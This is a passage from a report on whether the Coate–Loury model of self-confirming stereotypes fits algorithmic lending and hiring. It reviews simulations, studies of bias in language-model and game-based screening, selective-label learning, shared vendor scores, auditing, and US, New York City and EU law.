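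Jabbari and Wang (2026) summarize the findings from this approach in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. Repeatedly requiring equal acceptance rates, or equal true positive rates, can keep a disadvantaged group from catching up or widen the gap. A lender that seeks only profit avoids this harm if the chance of repayment at which it breaks even is higher than the chance at which borrowers' scores are expected to rise, though it may not close the gap. Xueru Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached similar conclusions with a model that keeps scores fixed and lets people's qualifications change.

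Hussein Mouzannar, Mesrob Ohannessian and Nathan Srebro (2019) assumed more generally that a group's next qualified share is some smooth function of the share of its qualified members and the share of its unqualified members that the rule accepts. Coate and Loury's G(ω(TPR − FPR)) can be one such function. That function always falls when the rule accepts more unqualified people, because training then makes less difference to a person's chance of being accepted. Mouzannar and his colleagues also allowed functions that rise, and Heidari and Kleinberg report their finding that accepting more unqualified people can produce a more qualified population. This might happen if people learned from the opportunity itself. Whether an easier standard helps or harms a group can therefore depend on which of these effects researchers assume is stronger.

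*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to jobs. It simulates a public employment service, inspired by a system in Austria, that decides which job-seekers to help. Employers see two skills, one of which is lower on average in the disadvantaged group. The service sees only the other skill, but it can use group membership to estimate the total. The service's help improves job-seekers' skills, and job-seekers do not choose whether to train.

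Models like these can show a policy harming people through bad loans or wasted help. But unless they include how people respond to incentives, they cannot show people training less because success has become easier, so a favourable result does not rule out the harm Coate and Loury warned about.

### Three studies from 2026

Researchers studying long-term fairness still mostly specify how people change. The table compares three studies from 2026 with the two earlier models. This report has already discussed two of the three studies. The third, *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), is a lending simulation.

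| Model | What a favourable decision can change | Who chooses to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Chen | The group's reputation and training costs | Workers |
| *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* | The family's status | Nobody |
| Jabbari and Wang | The person's score | The lender, by accepting early losses |
| Palit and colleagues | The borrower's wealth and how often the group applies | Nobody |
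| Valdrighi and colleagues | The person's score | Nobody |

Only Hu and Chen's model has workers who choose to invest, as Coate and Loury's do.

Jabbari and Wang measure how much profit a lender must give up to keep the groups' average scores close together. In a single round, the lender may lose almost all its profit, even if the groups start with nearly identical scores. Over many rounds, the cost can become small because the lender can lend to people who are unprofitable now but likely to improve. For example, a lender that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default expects to lose 0.2 on a borrower with a 60 per cent chance of repaying. If repayment raises the borrower's score by as much as default lowers it, the score will rise on average, and later loans may be profitable.

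The proof holds only under favourable conditions. In one version, everyone worth lending to must already be very unlikely to default, and each success must cut the risk of default by at least two-thirds. In another, the lender observes several loans before each change in a person's score, and every score must rise on average. Scores also have a maximum, so the gap closes as both groups approach it. The researchers then simulated a million people over 100 rounds without requiring risk to fall so quickly. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that required equal expected averages in every round. A real lender might not be able to wait, since a rival could take over its borrowers once they became profitable.

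Valdrighi and colleagues found a similar benefit from lending slightly below the break-even point, using American credit scores for black and white people. They simulated 500,000 applicants to a bank that lost five times as much on a default as it earned from a repayment, so it broke even when the chance of repayment was 83 per cent. The bank put a weight between 0 and 1 on reducing the rejection rate of the group it rejected more often. A default lowered a borrower's credit score by 150 points, and a rejection lowered an applicant's by 50.

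| Points gained by repaying | Chance of repayment above which a loan raises the average score | Smallest weight worth choosing | Threshold for black applicants at that weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 37.5 | 80% | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 67% | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the threshold for black applicants was about 655. At any weight below the one in the table, the bank could have given fairness more weight without increasing its later losses. The threshold for white applicants stayed the same, but when the bank instead tried to reduce the gap between the groups' rejection rates, it also raised the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to as much as 700. Under that goal, with repayment worth 75 points, the bank's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The simulation covers only one round of changes, so it cannot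 show when a bank could stop giving weight to fairness.

Palit and colleagues followed a lender for much longer. They used American census data on income to simulate 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with the men starting out wealthier. Each person has a fixed risk of default, and repaying a loan increases the borrower's wealth. A group applies more often when it is wealthier or has recently received more loans. The lender learned its policy over 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each, then used and updated it for another 3,000.

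The lender pursued profit and a fairness aim based on either true positive rates or average wealth. The table shows the final wealth gap between men and women for a learning algorithm that accounts for how applicants respond. When profit was the only aim, the gap was 1,181.

| Form of the fairness aim | Gap if the aim concerns true positive rates | Gap if it concerns wealth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reduce the difference between the groups | 1,087 | 47 |
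| Improve the position of the worse-off group | 208 | 3,082 |
| Raise the combined total | 535 | 1,956 |

Directly reducing the difference in wealth worked best, though it cost the lender about a third of its profit. Under the other two forms, aiming at wealth left a larger gap than aiming at true positive rates, so advising a lender to consider outcomes is not enough. Results for some aims also varied widely between runs.

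When the lender aimed at true positive rates, 15 to 26 per cent of each group never received a loan. When it aimed at wealth, almost everyone received one. This comparison favours wide lending because a borrower who defaults in the simulation loses nothing. In Liu and her colleagues' 2018 model, where default lowers a borrower's score, lending to nearly everyone could harm the people it was meant to help.

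The simulation also shows how a regulator could lift a constraint too early. The lender that aimed to equalize true positive rates soon did so, and the constraint then stopped affecting its decisions. But men applied four times as often as women, so they received four times as many loans per person and became wealthier than women. The constraint on the wealth gap still affected lending at the end of the 3,000 episodes, because men's head start kept reopening the gap.

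## Judging whether a real hiring system fits the model

The lenders and borrowers in these simulations behave as their designers specify, but anyone using the Coate–Loury model to choose a policy for a real hiring system first has to find out how that system works. Each row below gives a condition to check.

| Condition in the model | What to measure | What follows if it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
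| Group membership affects the standard | Scores of applicants who differ only in group; results for each job separately | Separate standards cannot sustain a stereotype, but a shared rule may still judge one group less accurately |
| Applicants know the standard | What they think training would do for their chances | A change in the standard may not change how many people train |
| They respond by gaining skill | Training taken up, and results on an independent test | The score becomes less informative and rewards training less |
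| Employers learn how skilled each whole group is | Where the training data come from, and any results for rejected applicants | The system's estimates may stay wrong when a group's skills change |
| No employer can influence the market alone | The share of jobs that one vendor screens, and who sets the threshold | The vendor may be able to end a stereotype or entrench it |

### Whether group membership affects the score

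The most direct check is to vary an applicant's group and keep everything else the same. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did this for 29 language models and 177 occupations. They built candidate profiles from public labour-market data, stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status, and separated the effects of these traits from those of qualifications. Models that had received further training to adapt them to human norms and preferences (alignment) chose women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men. They chose Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others.

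Most of these effects came from alignment training. Across ten pairs of models compared before and after it, the training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. The models' preference for Black candidates is the reverse of what field experiments have found among human employers.

Part of the pattern resembles statistical discrimination. Aligned models penalized women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more heavily when a profile omitted work experience, as if inferring weaker qualifications from group membership. But Coate and Loury's employers revise their beliefs when a group's skills change, whereas a language model stays the same unless someone retrains it. Its penalty on disabled applicants would remain even if they all became better qualified. A stereotype can therefore last in such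 a system without being self-confirming. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate.

A hiring system without group labels may still fit the model, because other information can stand in for the labels. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The games contain no obvious information about race, and the company tried to remove bias from every scoring model.

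Over all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The Black rate was 90 per cent of the white rate, above the 80 per cent threshold below which American regulators may investigate. But of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 fell below that threshold by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Only about 40 per cent of applicants reported their race, so the true extent of the disparity is uncertain.

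Pooling jobs can hide even large differences between groups. If an employer accepts 80 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another, the combined rates are both 60 per cent.

A gap in recommendations between groups may arise because the applicants differ in skill, or because the games measure skill less accurately in one group, the problem Liu and colleagues analysed. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs the true and false positive rates for each group. Bommasani and colleagues could not calculate these rates because they had no independent measure of the applicants' skill.

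### Whether applicants know the standard

Workers in the model know how much training would improve their chances, but real applicants may not even know who or what is assessing them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based test for a job. The testing company had not told them whether a person or an algorithm would judge the results. Their average guess was 4.7 on a scale from 1 (human) to 7 (algorithm). Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

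Across 12 further studies with 13,342 participants, people generally presented themselves as more analytical if they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed that AI values analytical traits. This belief is a guess about the standard and may be wrong, in which case an employer could change its threshold without changing how anyone prepares. Researchers could check applicants' beliefs by asking them to estimate their chances with and without a qualification, then comparing the answers with the system's actual true and false positive rates.

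Some people respond to a hiring system by not applying. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment in which 4,562 jobseekers received different information about how a service would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that the service used AI. Coate and Loury's model doesn't include this response, because every worker in it wants the better job. If qualified people are the most likely not to apply, a group's applicants will look less skilled even though the group itself has not changed.

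### Whether they gain skill or polish the application

In the model, applicants can improve their chances only by becoming qualified, but real applicants can also game the assessment. *Better Together* (2025) cites a survey in which most applicants admitted to claiming sought-after skills they lacked.

An experiment suggests that automated assessment can encourage people to put appearance ahead of quality. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images. They told some workers that ChatGPT would pick the best 30 per cent for a bonus, and told the others that a graduate student would. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions in less time. At any given length, their captions were worse by 12 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI graded them. These workers were also about twice as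 likely to use outside tools, which the researchers inferred mainly from pasted text, but this did not explain the lower quality. The sessions lasted 75 minutes on average, so the experiment measured effort, not whether workers acquired skills.

AI can also let applicants polish their applications with almost no effort. In April 2023 the online labour market Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved the most, so a tailored letter no longer distinguished good writers. The correlation between tailoring and employer contact fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores on the site and employer contact rose by 22 per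 cent.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used earlier data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing about workers' ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

In the Coate–Loury model, polish of this kind raises the FPR towards the TPR, which reduces the incentive to train. If, in the original worked example, a random tenth of untrained workers can produce signals identical to those of trained workers, and employers know this, a group that starts at 50 per cent qualified settles at 38 per cent. If a fifth can do so, the only self-confirming belief left is that no one in the group is qualified, and training stops. A policy that changes employers' beliefs cannot restore training, because the test has become too weak.

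A better test might help inexperienced applicants. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes research in which written applications become less informative, so a firm relies more on experience and rejects inexperienced people who would have been good matches. A fairly cheap additional assessment can restore their chances, which matters for a group whose members have had few opportunities to build a record.

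No known study has measured whether people acquire more or less skill because an algorithm will assess them. The studies above measured self-description, effort on one task, writing and willingness to apply. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) registers a randomized trial that combines training in AI skills with AI screening of CVs. The trial assigns people to the training, so it will show the effects of training but not whether screening makes people seek it.

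In a suitable experiment, researchers would tell randomly chosen people about a hiring system and its standard months before they apply. The researchers would offer every participant the same course, record who takes it, and later test skills separately from the application. Until someone runs such an experiment, predictions about how an algorithm affects training rest on theory and on laboratory games like those of Feltovich and colleagues.

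### Whether the system learns only from people it accepts

Employers in Coate and Loury's model learn what share of each group is qualified, including the people they don't hire, but a real employer sees how well people work only if it hires them. Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the outcome a system learns to predict.

The problem is worst for a group that the employer never hires. In the original worked example, a government could end B's exclusion by paying for training, because employers noticed when the share of B workers who were qualified rose from zero. With selective labels, employers would not see that rise, so they would keep rejecting newly trained B workers because of a belief that had been accurate but was now false.

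An employer can also misjudge a group by treating the members it hires as typical. Suppose half the group is qualified and the standard is 0.5, as in the better equilibrium of the worked example. Then 75 per cent of the people hired are qualified. An employer that mistakes this for the group's qualified share lowers the standard to 0.25, and fewer workers train. A smaller share of its next hires is qualified, so it raises the standard again. If it keeps making the same mistake, the standard ends up alternating between about 0.22 and 0.64, and the group's qualified share between 27 and 45 per cent.

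Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining a system once on data from only the people it accepted can produce a rule as far as possible from the one that complete data would support. This can happen even if people do not respond to the rule. In their example, every applicant would succeed, but the system accepts only the 10 per cent who score high on some feature. All of them succeed, and the system has no outcomes for the other 90 per cent, so it gives that feature the greatest weight it can.

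Their remedy is to assume the worst about rejected applicants, within limits that the system infers from similar applicants it accepted. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 observations in each of 400 rounds, this method came closer than four alternatives to the rule based on complete data. To set the limits, a lender must know how quickly the chance of success changes as applicants become less similar, which it cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In an additional experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender can estimate this rate by accepting a few applicants at random. They did not test the method on hiring.

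*Hiring as Exploration* uses one firm's application and hiring records to compare two algorithms. One picks the applicants with the best predictions. The other also favours applicants whose predictions are uncertain, because interviewing them provides information. For a group with few past hires, that information could correct a belief that ordinary retraining would preserve.

Some systems do not learn from job performance. To build a model for a client, pymetrics used at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as good examples and random people from its own database as bad ones. This trains the model to pick out people who resemble the current staff. Past discrimination can then affect the score even if the excluded group is now just as skilled. Some of the random "bad" examples may also be excellent candidates. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) presents a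 theoretical analysis of a similar case, in which a profit-seeking firm's algorithm learns from the decisions of a prejudiced recruiter.

If an employer never retrains its system, workers' responses cannot change the standard. The formula for workers' incentive to train still applies, but the model's account of self-confirming beliefs does not.

### Whether many employers share one system

No single employer in the Coate–Loury model can end a stereotype, but a company that supplies software to many employers might be able to. In the original worked example, B workers start training once more than 30 per cent of employers hold them to the standard they use for W workers. A vendor that set the standard for that share of jobs could bring this about alone.

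Some vendors may be large enough. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 per cent of the hundred largest American companies used HireVue's algorithms in 2023. But a vendor has this influence only if it, rather than its clients, decides whom to accept. It also needs clients who will tolerate losses on their first B hires. Workers would not necessarily gain either, since the firm with foresight described earlier used its influence to raise the threshold, which left every worker worse off.

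The pymetrics records suggest less influence. Most applicants applied for only one position that pymetrics screened, and each client's own employees shaped its model. Still, 42 models served positions at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company could receive the same score at another.

Different models from the same vendor also tended to reject the same people. Among applicants to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of applicants to ten positions. Both figures were higher than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections matched the pattern of independent decisions. The earlier researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ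 in quality, so accurate employers would reject the same weak candidates even without sharing software.

Shared scores matter for training because people usually apply more than once. Suppose each worker in the worked example applies to four employers and needs one acceptance. The table compares four independent tests with one score that all four employers use.

| Standard | Test | Chance of a job if trained | Chance if untrained | Gain from training |
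|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | Independent | 99.6% | 68.4% | 31 points |
| 0.50 | Shared | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50 points |
| 0.85 | Independent | 72.8% | 8.7% | 64 points |
| 0.85 | Shared | 27.8% | 2.3% | 26 points |

A shared score makes training more worthwhile at the easier standard, because untrained workers cannot keep trying until they get lucky. But it makes training much less worthwhile at the harder standard, because trained workers who do badly once have no second chance. A group that already faces a high standard could therefore lose its incentive to train when employers adopt the same software, even if the standard does not change.

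### What an auditor can check

Coate and Loury set aside the colour-blind rule because an outsider could not see the signals behind an employer's decisions, but hiring software can store those signals. The pymetrics records included applicants' game results and scores, and the company usually recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. A model also gives the same applicant the same score every time, so Bommasani and colleagues could run 495 models on 939 past applicants, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of the models.

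An auditor with the same access could test whether the standard differs between the groups by rescoring applications after changing only the group or a suspected proxy for it. Checking the threshold would not be enough, because a single cut-off on the probability of being qualified can result in different standards for the two groups. The auditor needs the model and its inputs as well as the scores.

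This makes a colour-blind rule enforceable for the part of hiring that software performs. A recruiter may still choose among the recommended applicants for unrecorded reasons, and pymetrics' clients used its recommendations in different ways. Equalized odds remains harder to enforce, because nobody can tell from stored scores how many rejected applicants were qualified. Randomly accepting a few applicants, or testing a sample independently, could provide that information.

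### What the law permits

American law restricts both separate standards and some unequal results, so employers have less freedom than in the model. As *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains, statistical discrimination is a form of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. It can be unlawful even when the employer relies on real experience of the group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore cannot lawfully satisfy an equal-rate rule by giving B applicants a lower cut-off on a test. The ban is also an obstacle to the separate thresholds that Liu and colleagues recommend when a score understates one group's skill.

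Disparate impact is a different legal claim about practices that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more often. If a group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, that can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself prove a violation, because the employer may show that the practice is necessary for the job. An employer worried about this claim can look for a test or model that produces a smaller gap and apply it to everyone. This approach is closer to the colour-blind preferences that Fryer and colleagues studied than to the equal-rate rule in Coate and Loury's model.

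In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which had required federal contractors to run affirmative action programmes for race and sex and was the source of the rules that Miller studied. In April, he issued Executive Order 14281, which made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. Neither action repealed the Civil Rights Act, and workers can still sue.

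New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. The audits compare selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they don't measure whether a tool gives each group the same incentive to train. A patronizing equilibrium, in which the rates are equal but the incentives are not, would therefore pass. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers, which can hide gaps in individual jobs, and that employers have considerable discretion to decide that the law does not cover them.

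The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues write that the main duties for such systems begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The duties include human oversight and automatic record-keeping. If the records include applicants' scores and the inputs used to produce them, European regulators could check an employer's standard directly.
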